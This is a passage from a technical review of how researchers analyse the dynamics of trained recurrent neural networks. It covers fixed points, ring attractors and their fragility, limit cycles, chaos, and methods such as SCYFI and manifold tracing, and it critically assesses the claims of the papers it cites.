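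Linear models can also describe the brain recordings. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models with external inputs to the responses of monkeys' prefrontal neurons. The models were accurate within each context, but two mechanisms fitted equally well. In one, context changed the recurrent dynamics, and in the other it slightly changed the inputs. A linear model can be accurate for the length of a trial without showing which mechanism the brain uses.

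### The sine generator's limit cycle

The second network also has 100 units and comes from Krause and colleagues. A constant input tells it which frequency of sine wave to produce. Earlier work on such networks had matched the frequency to the eigenvalues at a fixed point inside the loop, but they could not explain the wave's amplitude.

Marraffa and colleagues started from the same kind of fixed point. It has one pair of complex eigenvalues with positive real part, well separated from the rest, so the surface is two-dimensional and states spiral outward on it. They fitted the surface with a third-order polynomial and the motion on it with a sixth-order one. The fitted equation has an attracting limit cycle, which sets the amplitude and frequency of the output. When the input specified 1.9 Hz, the cycle's frequency was 1.92 Hz in the reduced model and 1.91 Hz in the full network.

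The mean trajectory error was nevertheless about 0.5, much higher than for the decision network. The small difference in frequency could explain part of this error. Two waves at 1.92 and 1.91 Hz drift apart by a hundredth of a cycle every second, and after about eight seconds they differ by up to half their amplitude. Marraffa and colleagues do not separate timing errors from errors in the loop's shape or size. The reduced model is thus good evidence that a limit cycle produces the wave and sets its frequency, but it predicts the network's exact state poorly far ahead.

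They also fitted a model that includes the input as a variable, with terms up to fourth order. Its frequencies agreed with those of the full network to within about 0.1 Hz. The model is less accurate than the one for a single input, but it replaces a separate linear analysis for every frequency. It also shows how the whole cycle changes with the input, which the linear systems at the fixed points cannot show. The earlier conclusion about frequency still holds because, for these networks, the rotation at the fixed point is usually close to the rotation on the cycle.

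### A ring with two fixed points

The third network comes from *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024), a study of 256-unit networks trained on up to 15 tasks. In one of these tasks, the network must remember a direction for 200 to 1,600 milliseconds after the stimulus disappears and then respond in that direction.

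For the memory period, Driscoll and colleagues found a ring of fixed points, which they called an approximate ring attractor. States near the ring moved toward it, but states along the ring neither converged nor separated noticeably, so the position on the ring could store any direction. When the researchers gradually changed the inputs from memory-period to response-period inputs, the ring persisted and rotated so that it affected the output. The network used the same ring for related tasks.

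The list of fixed points included slow points, where q (half the squared size of the update) was between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³. At the upper limit, the state moves about 0.045 per step, or 0.45 in ten steps at a steady speed. At the lower limit, it hardly moves. The search is therefore evidence for a ring on which movement is slow during the task, but it does not show that every point on the ring is truly fixed.

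Marraffa and colleagues examined a network of this kind with the inputs of the memory period. They started from an unstable fixed point with two growing directions and fitted a surface and an equation in two variables, both of third order. The trajectories on this surface approached a ring and then drifted along it to a single attractor. The equation had a second unstable fixed point, on the ring. Two heteroclinic orbits (paths that connect two different fixed points) led from this point to the attractor, one in each direction around the ring.

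The ring is therefore real, but it has only two fixed points instead of a continuous set. At the attractor, the two slowest eigenvalues are −0.0496 and −5.02, so a nearby state approaches the ring about a hundred times faster than it moves along the ring. This is why a search with a loose cutoff finds slow points all the way around.

For long delays, the predictions differ sharply. On a true ring attractor without noise, every direction would remain stored indefinitely. On a ring with one attractor, almost every stored direction would eventually turn into the same one. To see how slow this could be, suppose that the angle θ between the state and the attractor follows

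dθ/dt = −0.0496 sin θ,

which has one attractor and one unstable point on opposite sides of the ring. Marraffa and colleagues do not state the unit of time. If it is one second, a memory that starts 90 degrees from the attractor drifts by about 4.5 degrees in 1.6 seconds, the longest delay in training. Driscoll and colleagues counted a response as correct if it was within 18 degrees of the target. The memory would pass that limit after about 6.4 seconds, and after a minute it would be less than 6 degrees from the attractor.

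This is only a simple model of the drift, but it shows that both accounts can fit the same behavior during the task. The ring stores directions well enough for the delays used in training, and training did not require longer storage. Testing longer delays would distinguish the accounts, because noise on a true ring would spread each memory in both directions, while the drift would pull all memories toward the same point.

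The finding that several tasks share a ring also largely holds, because it concerns where the ring lies and how it moves between tasks. The claim that no bifurcation occurs as the inputs change is less certain. A search that accepts slow points as fixed points can miss a bifurcation in which two fixed points on the ring merge and vanish, because the slow points left behind still look like an unbroken ring.

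The revised account could also be missing fixed points. The fitted trajectories had a mean error of around 0.1, and motion along the ring is so slow that a small error could hide another attractor and another unstable point. The model also consists of two third-order equations in two variables, which can have at most nine isolated fixed points, so it could not represent a ring with ten or more. Marraffa and colleagues say the same structure appears to be common to all networks trained on short-term memory, but their evidence comes from one network, and others could have more attractors on the ring.

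### What the fitted models depend on

The method extends the linear analysis but still relies on it. It needs at least one fixed point whose approximate location is known, and the eigenvalues there determine which surface to fit and how many variables to use. If no clear gap separates the slow eigenvalues from the rest, the analyst must choose where to divide them. The surface also describes only the part of the state space that it reaches. In the sine generator, for instance, the limit cycle attracts every state on the surface except the fixed point, but another attractor could exist elsewhere.

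All three main analyses hold the input constant and treat each period of a trial as a separate system. For the decision network, Marraffa and colleagues also added weak random noise with the sensory inputs off, excluding values more than three standard deviations from the mean. The attractor then became a moving state, and the slow curve moved with it. This result extends the account to small disturbances, but not to strong inputs that change before the state has settled.

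The evidence also covers only one network per task. Krause and colleagues had trained 20 networks on each of the first two tasks. Repeating the analysis on the others would show whether the attractor near the origin and the four folds are typical of networks that make these decisions or particular to one set of weights.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the paper by Marraffa and colleagues. It had no comments in October 2025 on Sciety, a website for discussing preprints, but it had only just come out. Researchers still use fixed-point analysis on the 15-task networks. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025), a set of simulated systems for testing models of neural activity, includes these networks partly because their inputs stay constant within each period. This lets researchers compare the fixed points from one period to the next.

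## What happens to slow points when the weights are disturbed

The lines, rings and sheets of slow points in trained networks approximate a continuous attractor, in which every state is exactly a fixed point. Almost any change to the weights destroys a continuous attractor. Training adjusts weights in noisy steps, and the strengths of connections in the brain fluctuate constantly, so explanations based on these structures would apply to almost no real network if they needed exact fixed points.

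### Why exact lines and rings are fragile

A plot of velocity along a line of states crosses zero at a slope at an isolated attractor. A small change in the weights shifts the curve slightly, but it still crosses zero nearby, so the attractor moves and survives. Along a continuous attractor, the velocity is zero everywhere, so the curve lies flat on the axis. A small change in the weights lifts or lowers it almost everywhere and leaves at most a few crossings. Neuroscientists call this sensitivity the fine-tuning problem.

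Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, give an extreme example. If all the weights in dx/dt = tanh(Wx) are zero, every state is a fixed point, but only until the first training step changes the weights. They also distinguish noise in the weights, which changes the dynamics, from noise in the state, which only moves the network to a different state. A continuous attractor corrects the part of this movement that points away from the attractor.

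Most networks have no protection against this problem, but a designer can avoid it by leaving out any adjustable weight that could break the line. The original LSTM, which has no forget gate, contains one built-in line attractor per unit, and training cannot remove it.

### A line of memories in two neurons

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, study what is left after the line breaks. Their smallest example has two neurons that inhibit each other:

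dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and nonnegative activities is a fixed point. Between the two ends of this line segment, both rows of the Jacobian are (−1, −1). Its eigenvalues are 0 along the line and −2 perpendicular to it.

Suppose each neuron gets a small weight of −2s onto itself, where it had none, and the inhibition between them weakens by s. The eigenvalue along the line becomes −3s, and the network has a single attractor near the middle of the old line. If instead each neuron gets a weight of s onto itself and the inhibition strengthens by 2s, the eigenvalue becomes 3s. The middle point is then a saddle, with one attractor near each end of the line.

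Ságodi and colleagues use s = 0.1, but the contrast is clearer with s = 0.001. In the network with one attractor, a stored value moves 3% of the way to the middle in 10 units of time and 95% of the way in 1,000. In the network with two attractors, a state that starts a tenth of the way from the saddle to one end takes about 770 units to reach that end. Both networks eventually lose the stored value, but over short periods either would hold it almost as well as the original.

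If the four weight changes are random and independent, the network ends up with a single attractor three times out of four. Otherwise it has two attractors and a saddle. An end of the line survives as an attractor only if the active neuron's weight onto itself increases by more than its weight onto the silent neuron. (The paper's appendix reverses this inequality, but its worked examples agree with the rule.) Each end therefore survives half the time, and both survive a quarter of the time. When neither end survives, the only attractor lies between them. Other outcomes, such as a tilted but intact line, require an exact coincidence among the weight changes.

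### Rings that break into separate fixed points

Storing a direction takes a ring of fixed points instead of a line. Ságodi and colleagues disturbed a published model of how fruit flies keep track of which way they are facing. In the six-neuron version, the fixed points form a hexagon. Random weight changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 broke the hexagon into 2 to 12 fixed points, with attractors and saddles alternating around it. Scaling a given change within the range they tested did not alter the number of fixed points.

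Other models form an exact ring only with infinitely many neurons, so any finite version is already a disturbed ring. One of them, with N tanh neurons, has N attractors spaced around the ring. Another, with a low-rank weight matrix, had 4, 8 or 12 fixed points or a limit cycle, depending on the version. Despite these differences, the state moved quickly to a closed loop near the original ring and then slowly along it.

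### The persistent manifold theorem

A theorem by Fenichel explains why the loop survives. Suppose dx/dt = F(x) has a continuous attractor M, and a disturbance changes the system to

dx/dt = F(x) + εp(x),

where p has a maximum size of 1 and ε measures the strength of the disturbance. The theorem has three conditions:

- F and p are smooth, and M is connected and compact. A ring or a line segment with its ends is compact, but an infinite line is not.
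- At every state on M, the eigenvalues for the directions that lead off M have real parts below some fixed negative number. Mathematicians call this normal hyperbolicity. It means that M attracts nearby states at a guaranteed minimum rate.
- The disturbance is small enough, both in size and in how sharply it varies from state to state.

The disturbed system then has a slow manifold of the same shape as M, at a distance from M roughly proportional to ε or less. It still attracts nearby states, and a state on it stays on it, except that it may leave through an edge if the manifold has one. The speed along it is also at most roughly proportional to ε. (The two-neuron model isn't smooth, because max has a kink, but a version of the theorem covers it because its line attracts all states.)

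The Hartman-Grobman theorem does not apply to fixed points with neutral directions. Fenichel's theorem allows neutral directions that run along the manifold, but it guarantees only that the manifold survives a small enough disturbance, not that the fixed points on it do. Neither theorem gives a bound on how small the disturbance must be.

On a ring, the possibilities are limited. Apart from exceptional cases, either attractors and saddles alternate around it, or it has no fixed points and the state circulates forever. The simplest example that Ságodi and colleagues use is

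dr/dt = r(1 − r)

dθ/dt = 0,

where r is the distance from the origin and θ is the stored angle. Every state with r = 1 is a fixed point. The table shows what happens when a disturbance replaces the zero in the second equation with each of three small velocities, none of them faster than 0.001 radians per unit of time.

| New dθ/dt | Long-run behavior | Average error after 10 units | After 100 units | After 10,000 units |
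|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 sin θ | One attractor | 0.4° | 3.6° | 90° |
| 0.001 sin 6θ | Six attractors | 0.4° | 3.6° | 15° |
| 0.001 | Limit cycle | 0.6° | 5.7° | 147° |

These memories are nearly indistinguishable for the first 100 time units. Later, the ring with one attractor has lost almost all information about the angle, the ring with six still retains it roughly, and the limit cycle has carried it more than one and a half times around. A bifurcation can therefore transform a network's long-term behavior while barely affecting its behavior during a task.

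### How fast a memory can degrade

Ságodi and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the state starts on the slow manifold and no input or noise arrives, then after time t

average distance from the starting state ≤ t × (maximum speed on the manifold).

The bound holds for each stored value as well as for the average, because a state can travel no farther than the maximum speed multiplied by the elapsed time. In the table, the maximum speed is 0.001, so the error after 100 time units is at most 0.1 radians, or 5.7°. The limit cycle reaches this bound because it moves at the maximum speed everywhere. After 10,000 time units the bound is 573°, which is useless because errors on a ring cannot exceed 180°. At that point, the number and spacing of the attractors determine the error.

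A converse also holds. If the maximum speed on a compact, attracting slow manifold is η, then some change to the dynamics of size at most η turns the manifold into a continuous attractor. This change subtracts the velocity on the manifold and fades out a short distance from it. The maximum speed therefore measures how far a network is from having a continuous attractor, and anyone who has located the manifold can calculate it. This justifies calling a ring with a few fixed points, like the one in the re-analysed memory network, an approximate ring attractor.

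However, this is a distance between equations of motion, not sets of weights. There may be no setting of the weights that produces the correction needed to stop the drift.

### Networks trained to remember an angle

To find out whether training leads to such manifolds, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks. In one, the network tracked a direction for 256 steps from an input that specified how fast to turn. In the other, the network saw a target on a circle, waited 50 to 400 steps, and then indicated where it had been. They used LSTMs, GRUs and ungated networks with three response curves. For each type, they trained ten networks at each of three sizes, the largest with 256 units (128 for LSTMs). They added noise to the state during training.

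They then ran each network without input for 16 times the length of the task, kept the slow parts of the trajectories, and fitted a closed curve through them. Places where the direction of movement reversed were fixed points. The most common result was a ring with alternating attractors and saddles, though the number of fixed points varied widely. A less common result was a slow torus, a doughnut-shaped surface covered with limit cycles. On the torus, the state kept moving, but mostly in a direction that did not affect the output, so the stored angle changed little.

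In the direction-tracking networks, the average error after 256 steps of memory stayed within the bound. In the long run, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Some networks were about equally accurate over the trained duration but differed greatly in accuracy afterward, so we cannot tell how accurate a network will be later by testing it at the trained duration. A network with eight equally spaced attractors eventually retains only which eighth of the circle the angle was in.

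These results support the account for networks that learn the task well and resist noise. Ságodi and colleagues left out networks whose error was above 1% of the target signal's power. They searched for slow states whose output lies near the target circle, so they could have missed a network that stores the angle in some other way. They also did not disturb the weights of the trained networks, so the evidence on that comes from an older experiment.

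### Adding noise to trained weights

Sussillo and Barak added random noise to every recurrent weight in their 100-unit averaging network, which stores its last two input pulses on a sheet of slow points. They used noise levels from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 and tested 50 disturbed networks per level on 1,000 examples each.

The most detailed analysis used weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.006. The sheet of slow points stayed in about the same place, but all of its points became faster, and a separate fixed point appeared away from it. The output drifted between pulses, but the mean squared error, averaged over the disturbed networks, stayed below 0.01.

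Whether that counts as robust depends on the comparison. Always answering zero would give a mean squared error of about 0.17, so the disturbed networks clearly still did the task. But the original network's error was 10⁻⁷, so the noise may have increased it up to 100,000-fold. Sussillo and Barak also chose this noise level because it was large but still let the network function. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism degrades gradually, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism tolerates any particular amount of noise.

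They did not explain why the sheet survived. Ságodi and colleagues attribute it to the persistent manifold theorem, which predicts that a small disturbance will move the sheet slightly and make the state drift along it. The theorem doesn't rule out new fixed points elsewhere, such as the one that appeared.

### A flatter ring isn't always a better memory

If speed along the ring limits short-term accuracy, one might try to build networks whose rings are as flat as possible. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, using divisive normalization, a mechanism common in the cortex. In their network, the activity of an inhibitory population divides the input to each excitatory unit. They compared the network with GRUs and LSTMs on the same two kinds of task.

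When tracking a direction, the GRUs and LSTMs mostly formed rings of separate attractors and saddles. The networks with division had flatter rings with fewer attractors, more saddles and some limit cycles. On the delayed-target task, which the GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn, most fixed points in the networks with division were "marginal", and the maximum speed was between about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ per step. The bound therefore limits the output's movement during a 400-step delay to at most 0.04 to 0.4, or about 2° to 23° on a circle of radius 1.

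Gu and colleagues count a fixed point as marginal if the absolute value of its largest eigenvalue is within 0.001 of 1. At 0.999, a disturbance halves in about 690 steps. That is slow compared with the delays in training, but an exact continuous attractor would never correct a disturbance along the ring. The tolerance may also explain the surplus of saddles. Attractors and saddles have to alternate on an attracting ring, so there should be equal numbers of each, and some of the missing attractors could be among the marginal points.

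Gu and colleagues also ran the networks for up to 2,048 steps. On the tracking task, the error of the networks with division kept growing. In networks with separate attractors, the state settled into the nearest attractor early on, which caused a small rounding error, but the error then stayed bounded.

Gu and colleagues attribute the growing error to random drift, which the speed bound does not include. If noise shifts the stored angle by a random 0.01 radians per step on a perfectly flat ring, the typical error after n steps is 0.01√n radians, or about 11° after 400 steps and 26° after 2,048. An attractor would push the angle back, but a flat ring does not. The best ring therefore depends on how long the memory has to last and how noisy the network is.

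Gu and colleagues conclude that division overcomes the fine-tuning problem, but their robustness test varied the noise in the state, not the weights. Performance declined gradually as the state got noisier. The effect of changing the trained weights is still unknown.

### When the slow manifold does not survive

What counts as a small disturbance depends on how strongly the manifold attracts. Consider a ring with attraction rate k and a disturbance of strength c that pulls the state toward the origin:

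dr/dt = kr(1 − r) − cr.

The disturbed ring has radius 1 − c/k. If c is 0.1 and k is 1, the ring shrinks by a tenth and still attracts. If k is also 0.1, the ring disappears and every state goes to the origin. The memory is then lost at a rate unrelated to the slow drift around the old ring, so the speed bound no longer applies.

Ságodi and colleagues found both kinds of failure. In their low-rank model, having few neurons acts as a large disturbance, and the ring disappeared in very small networks. They also tested a method that builds a 10-neuron network from a list of desired fixed points and eigenvalues. The resulting network had a ring, and states returned to it after a push of 0.01 within the ring's plane. But a push of just 0.00001 out of that plane typically made them leave permanently. The method had specified the eigenvalues at only three points, and some of the states between those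 points did not attract in every direction.

An analyst who finds slow points with one near-zero eigenvalue and a clear gap below it should therefore check that gap all the way around the ring. Even a gap everywhere may not be enough because, as with the disturbances that grow before they decay, directions that are far from perpendicular can turn a push off the ring into a large movement along it. *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-memory Recurrent Networks* (2026) accounts for this by splitting a disturbance into four parts, according to whether each part acts on displacements along the memory or away from it, and which of the two it produces. Its bounds on memory loss use measurements of all four parts, and it offers no global guarantee based on a single number.

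Even when the manifold survives, drift along it can build up into a large error over a long delay. To guarantee that drift causes less than 5° of error on a ring, the maximum speed must be below about 0.003 radians per second for a 30-second delay and below about 0.000024 for an hour. Speed grows in proportion to the disturbance, so the hour-long delay requires weights about 120 times more precise.

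## Cycles, chaos and basin boundaries that a search for fixed points does not find

On a ring or line of slow points, the state barely moves. Other networks have attractors on which the state never slows down, and a single unit is enough to produce one. Let its state z change in steps according to

z(t+1) = 0.25z(t) + 1 if z(t) is zero or negative

z(t+1) = −2.8z(t) + 1 if z(t) is positive.

A single formula, 0.25z − 3.05 max(0, z) + 1, describes both lines. The function max(0, z) is a ReLU, which is zero for negative states and equal to the state for positive ones.

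The only fixed point is 1/3.8, or about 0.263. The slope there is −2.8, so in the linearization a displacement switches sides and grows 2.8-fold at every step. A displacement of 0.01 would reach almost 300 after ten steps. In the actual network, a state that starts 0.01 from the fixed point stays between −1.8 and 1 and settles into a steady alternation between 0.735 and −1.059. Two steps multiply a small disturbance of this cycle by 0.25 × −2.8 = −0.7, so the cycle is stable. Every starting state reaches it except those that land exactly on the fixed point.

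If the slope for positive states changes from −2.8 to −4.5, the network still has one fixed point, which is still unstable. But the alternation is now unstable too, because the product of its two slopes, 0.25 × −4.5 = −1.125, has magnitude greater than 1. Every longer cycle is also unstable, because any step that shrinks a small gap between states is followed by one that expands it by more. From almost every starting state, the network now behaves chaotically, and its state wanders between −3.5 and 1 without repeating. A tiny gap between two states grows by at least 12.5% every two steps on average, so the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of such gaps, is positive. The slope at the fixed point does not show whether the state will alternate or wander.

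With a second variable, a network can have several attracting cycles and no attracting fixed point. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, give an example with almost the same slopes:

| | If x ≤ 0 | If x > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x(t+1) | 0.253x + 0.8y + 1 | −2.83x + 0.8y + 1 |
| y(t+1) | −0.4x + 0.2y | 0.5x + 0.2y |

The only fixed point is a saddle at x ≈ 0.30. One attractor is a two-step cycle in which x alternates between 1.18 and −1.68. The other is a three-step cycle in which x takes the values 7.8, −19.6 and −0.5. (These weights come from the paper's appendix. With those in its main text, the three-step cycle does not exist.)

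### What a numerical search leaves out

The usual search minimizes q, half the squared speed. In the alternating network it finds only the fixed point, because the state moves by 1.79 at every step of the cycle. A search for states that return after two steps can find the cycle, but each possible cycle length requires a separate search. In continuous time there are no steps to count, so the search must also solve for the period.

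Global continuation finds attracting cycles by running simulations from many starting states. Unstable cycles, some of which lie on basin boundaries, are harder to find this way because the simulated state moves away from them.

The search can also miss fixed points, as it did in Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues surveyed networks trained on the same task, but compared only those with the most common number of fixed points and discarded the rest, less than 10% of the total. Some of the discarded networks may really have had a different number, while in others the search may have missed a few.

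For the remaining networks, they started the state near each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached next. The resulting graphs were very similar across network types. They are good evidence of how the listed points connect, but would not include an attractor that cannot be reached from any listed point.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues count a state as a fixed point if the network's activity changes very slowly there compared with the timescale of the task, so their graphs may include points that are not truly fixed.

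### Following a curve through the fixed points

In 2018, Garrett Katz and James Reggia proposed a search that does not depend on which states the network has visited. It starts with a direction c in the state space and looks for all states whose velocity points along c or exactly against it:

F(x) = αc for some number α.

For a network of N units, these are N equations in N + 1 unknowns (the N state variables and α), so the solutions normally form a curve, which Katz and Reggia call a directional fiber. Every fixed point lies on it, because F(x) = 0 satisfies the equation with α = 0. A search can therefore follow the curve by continuation and record a fixed point wherever α is zero.

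In Sussillo and Barak's two-variable example, which has a saddle at the origin and an attractor on either side, the choice of direction c affects which fixed points a search along the fiber finds. For c = (1, 0), the fiber is the line x₂ = x₁/2, where the second velocity, x₁/2 − x₂, is zero. This line passes through the saddle and both attractors. For c = (−0.1, 1), the fiber consists of three separate curves with one fixed point on each, so a search that starts at the saddle finds neither attractor. The whole fiber always contains every fixed point, but tracing one piece does not rule out fixed points on the others. Eisenmann and colleagues note that such methods often scale poorly with network size and are not designed to find cycles.

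### Solving for cycles in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, every unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is exactly linear apart from a constant, so one can solve for a fixed point instead of searching for slow states. A network of M units has up to 2ᴹ on-off patterns, each with its own linear region. A cycle of k steps can follow about 2ᴹᵏ sequences of these patterns, which is more than a million for two units and ten steps.

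Eisenmann and colleagues developed an algorithm called SCYFI that usually needs to check only a small share of these combinations. They developed it mainly to study what happens to networks during training. For a network z(t+1) = Az(t) + W max(0, z(t)) + h, SCYFI works as follows.

1. Choose a cycle length k and guess an on-off pattern at random for each of the k steps.
2. Solve the linear equations for the cycle that these patterns would produce. For a fixed point, the solution is z = (I − A − WD)⁻¹h, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off.
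3. Compare the signs of the solution with the guess. If they match, the cycle is real, and the algorithm adds it to the list unless it is already there.
4. If they do not match, use the signs of the solution as the next guess and return to step 2. After a set number of attempts, start again from a new random guess.

If the first guess for a fixed point in the alternating network is "off", the solution is 1.333. This is positive, so the next guess is "on", which gives the real fixed point at 0.263. For two-step cycles, the guesses "on, off" and "off, on" both give the alternation immediately. The guesses "on, on" and "off, off" lead back to the fixed point, so the algorithm has to restart.

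A match proves, up to rounding error, that the fixed point or cycle exists. The method uses no speed cutoff. Multiplying the Jacobians along the cycle shows whether it is stable. If the equations have no unique solution, the network is at a bifurcation or has a continuous set of fixed points.

In networks with two variables, the number of combinations SCYFI typically checked before finding a first cycle grew only linearly with the cycle's length. To test larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues constructed systems with a known fixed point and counted how many regions SCYFI checked before finding it. With weights of a size typical for trained networks, this number grew roughly with the square of the number of variables. It grew much more slowly when the weights were small and the fixed point was stable. These tests measure how long SCYFI takes to find one fixed point or cycle, and finding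 all of them may take much longer.

One trained network in the SCYFI paper has six variables and 20 ReLUs and reproduces the voltage of a neuron from a rodent's cortex. SCYFI found that the network's spiking is a stable cycle of 39 steps. Because the network has six variables, at most 60,460 of the roughly one million on-off patterns of its ReLUs can occur, but there are still about 10¹⁸⁶ ways to choose a sequence of 39 patterns. The trained networks whose sizes the paper reports have ten variables or fewer.

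The paper's abstract describes SCYFI as a heuristic for detecting all fixed points and cycles, but a finished search does not prove that its list is complete. The general guarantee requires enough random restarts to try every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. With 20 ReLUs, it takes about 4.8 million restarts to have a 99% chance of trying a particular pattern. Finding a two-step cycle requires trying a particular pair of patterns, which takes about five trillion restarts for the same chance. Eisenmann and colleagues prove faster convergence only for special kinds of weights. SCYFI also searches only for cycles up to a length the analyst specifies, and it cannot list a chaotic attractor because the attractor never repeats.

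Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, also solve for fixed points exactly, but only in regions that the network visits. They record the order of these visits because they consider fixed-point analysis alone to be local and unable to describe transitions between regions. Since a linear region normally contains at most one fixed point, a network with Q isolated fixed points needs at least Q regions and therefore at least log₂ Q ReLUs. For example, a ReLU network with 26 fixed points, as many as Sussillo and Barak found in the three-bit network, needs at least five ReLUs, and may need more because training might not produce the necessary regions.

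### Tracing the boundary from a saddle

To tell which starting states lead to which attractor, one needs the stable manifolds of the saddles as well as a list of attractors. A saddle's stable manifold contains all states that converge to the saddle, and its unstable manifold contains all states on trajectories leading away from it. If small perturbations grow along only one direction at the saddle, its stable manifold has one dimension fewer than the state space, so it can separate two basins. The eigenvectors give the directions of both manifolds at the saddle, but the manifolds can bend farther away.

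Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, trace these manifolds from one linear region to the next.

1. Find a saddle or saddle cycle with SCYFI. In its own region, the stable manifold is exactly flat, and the eigenvectors of the shrinking directions span it.
2. Choose points on this flat piece at random and run the network backward until they enter neighboring regions.
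3. In each new region, fit a flat or curved piece through the points that arrive there.
4. Repeat from the new pieces. For the unstable manifold, start with the growing directions and run the network forward.

To step backward, the algorithm has to guess which units were on in the previous state. It solves the equations for one pattern, checks the result by running the network forward, and tries other patterns if the check fails.

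This requires every state to have exactly one predecessor. The alternating network fails this condition because 0.263 and −2.947 both lead to 0.263. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that makes the determinants of the Jacobians positive. In their tests, applying it to 1% of the regions was enough to make nearly the whole network reversible. The method is easiest to use on networks trained with this penalty, though they describe a slower version for networks whose state jumps erratically between regions.

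They first tested it on maps of two variables with an attracting fixed point. In each map, the edge of the basin was the stable manifold of a saddle cycle, which a search for fixed points would not have found. The cycle had three steps in one map and four in the other. In both cases, the boundary agreed with simulations from a grid of starting states.

Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues then traced basin boundaries in trained networks. One network had 15 variables, six of them with ReLUs, and two attractors that represented the two choices in a decision task. The attractors were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so the smallest push that could reverse a choice was about the same for both.

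Their largest example has 25 variables, again with six ReLUs, and reproduces recordings of a cortical neuron. A 24-dimensional boundary separates an attracting fixed point, which corresponds to rest, from a stable 38-step cycle, which corresponds to spiking. The resting state is about 1.2 from the boundary, and the lowest point of the spiking cycle is about 2.3 from it. Starting the spiking can therefore take a smaller push than stopping it at that point in the cycle.

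To check the traced boundaries, they ran the network from points on them and measured how close the state came to the saddle, relative to its starting distance. Points on the true stable manifold should approach the saddle, while most other points should not. On their quality scale, where 1 is ideal, the decision network scored 0.95 and the neuron model 0.76. The second score means that at least 76% of randomly chosen states could be distinguished from every sampled boundary point. The check tests whether the traced points are on the boundary, so it cannot detect parts of the boundary that the algorithm never reached.

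Tracing gives a flat piece of the boundary exactly once there are enough accurate points to determine it, but it only approximates curved pieces. The random points may miss a neighboring region, and a boundary will also be missing if SCYFI did not find its saddle. In the worst case, the computation doubles with each additional ReLU. However, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks use far fewer regions than they could, so tracing only the part of the state space that the data cover may take much less computation.

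### Crossings that reveal chaos

The two manifolds of a single saddle can also cross. A state at such a crossing came from the saddle and will return to it. All its earlier and later states also lie on both manifolds, so one crossing implies infinitely many. The manifolds must stretch and fold repeatedly to pass through all of them, and this produces chaos.

In a two-variable map, the traced manifolds crossed where a separate calculation predicted. Lyapunov exponents confirmed that the map had a chaotic attractor over a range of constant inputs. This is stronger evidence of chaos than an irregular-looking simulation, because a long cycle can also look irregular. But a crossing alone does not prove that the network stays chaotic. The chaotic states may repel nearby trajectories, so a typical trajectory moves irregularly near them for a while and then settles at an ordinary attractor.

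Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues also found that, in a network trained on human electrocardiograms, the unstable manifold of one saddle crosses the stable manifold of another. They write that such crossings inevitably lead to chaos and that this one confirms chaos in the heart signal. Neither conclusion follows. A system whose state always moves downhill can have a path from one saddle to a lower one without any chaos. Chaos also requires a path back to the first saddle. Even with that path, the result would establish chaos only in the trained network, and we would still need evidence that the heart behaves in the same way.

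Chaos also limits the tracing, because the manifolds can fold into fractals, with finer folds at every scale. No finite set of flat and curved pieces can reproduce all of these folds, so the algorithm can still find crossings but cannot map the whole boundary.

### Learning a function that is zero on the boundary

Dabholkar and Barak find basin boundaries without starting from a saddle and without requiring ReLUs. They look for a function ψ that gives each state a number and grows exponentially as the network runs:

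ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0))e^(λt), with λ > 0.

Suppose ψ is finite and continuous on the boundary. A state on the boundary normally stays in a bounded region and never reaches either attractor, so ψ cannot grow forever along its path and must be zero there. Off the boundary, ψ grows without limit as the state approaches an attractor.

For dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at −1 and 1, one such function with λ = 1 is

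ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|.

ψ is zero only at the boundary, x = 0, whereas q is zero at all three fixed points. ψ is 0.10 at x = 0.1 and 2.06 at x = 0.9, so the state takes ln(2.06/0.10), or about three units of time, to move from the first point to the second. In this sense ψ turns the nonlinear system into a linear one. This does not contradict the theorem that no continuous one-to-one map can do this for a network with two memories, because ψ is infinite at the memories.

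In most networks, nobody can write down ψ as a formula. Dabholkar and Barak train a second neural network to approximate it. Differentiating the growth equation gives

∇ψ(x) · F(x) = λψ(x),

where ∇ψ is the gradient of ψ. The training reduces the difference between the two sides at many sampled states, so it does not need to simulate whole trajectories. This saves time near a boundary, where the state often moves very slowly.

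But the equation has unwanted solutions, the simplest of which is ψ = 0 everywhere. To rule it out, Dabholkar and Barak divide the error by the error they get when they pair the left-hand side for each state with the right-hand side for a different state. The function ψ could also be zero throughout one basin, so they add a penalty that favors positive values in some basins and negative values in others.

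A network that stores several bits has several boundaries, and ψ may capture only one of them. To find the others, Dabholkar and Barak locate points on different boundaries by repeatedly halving the interval between two attractors and simulating the network from the middle. They then train several functions on samples around these points. The product of these functions is zero wherever any one of them is zero, so it can represent all the boundaries together. The method requires knowing the attractors beforehand, and it can still miss a boundary that none of the functions learned.

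The method also works when there are no fixed points to find. In one of their examples, the state circles the origin at a constant rate while its distance r from the origin follows

dr/dt = (r − 2) − (r − 2)³.

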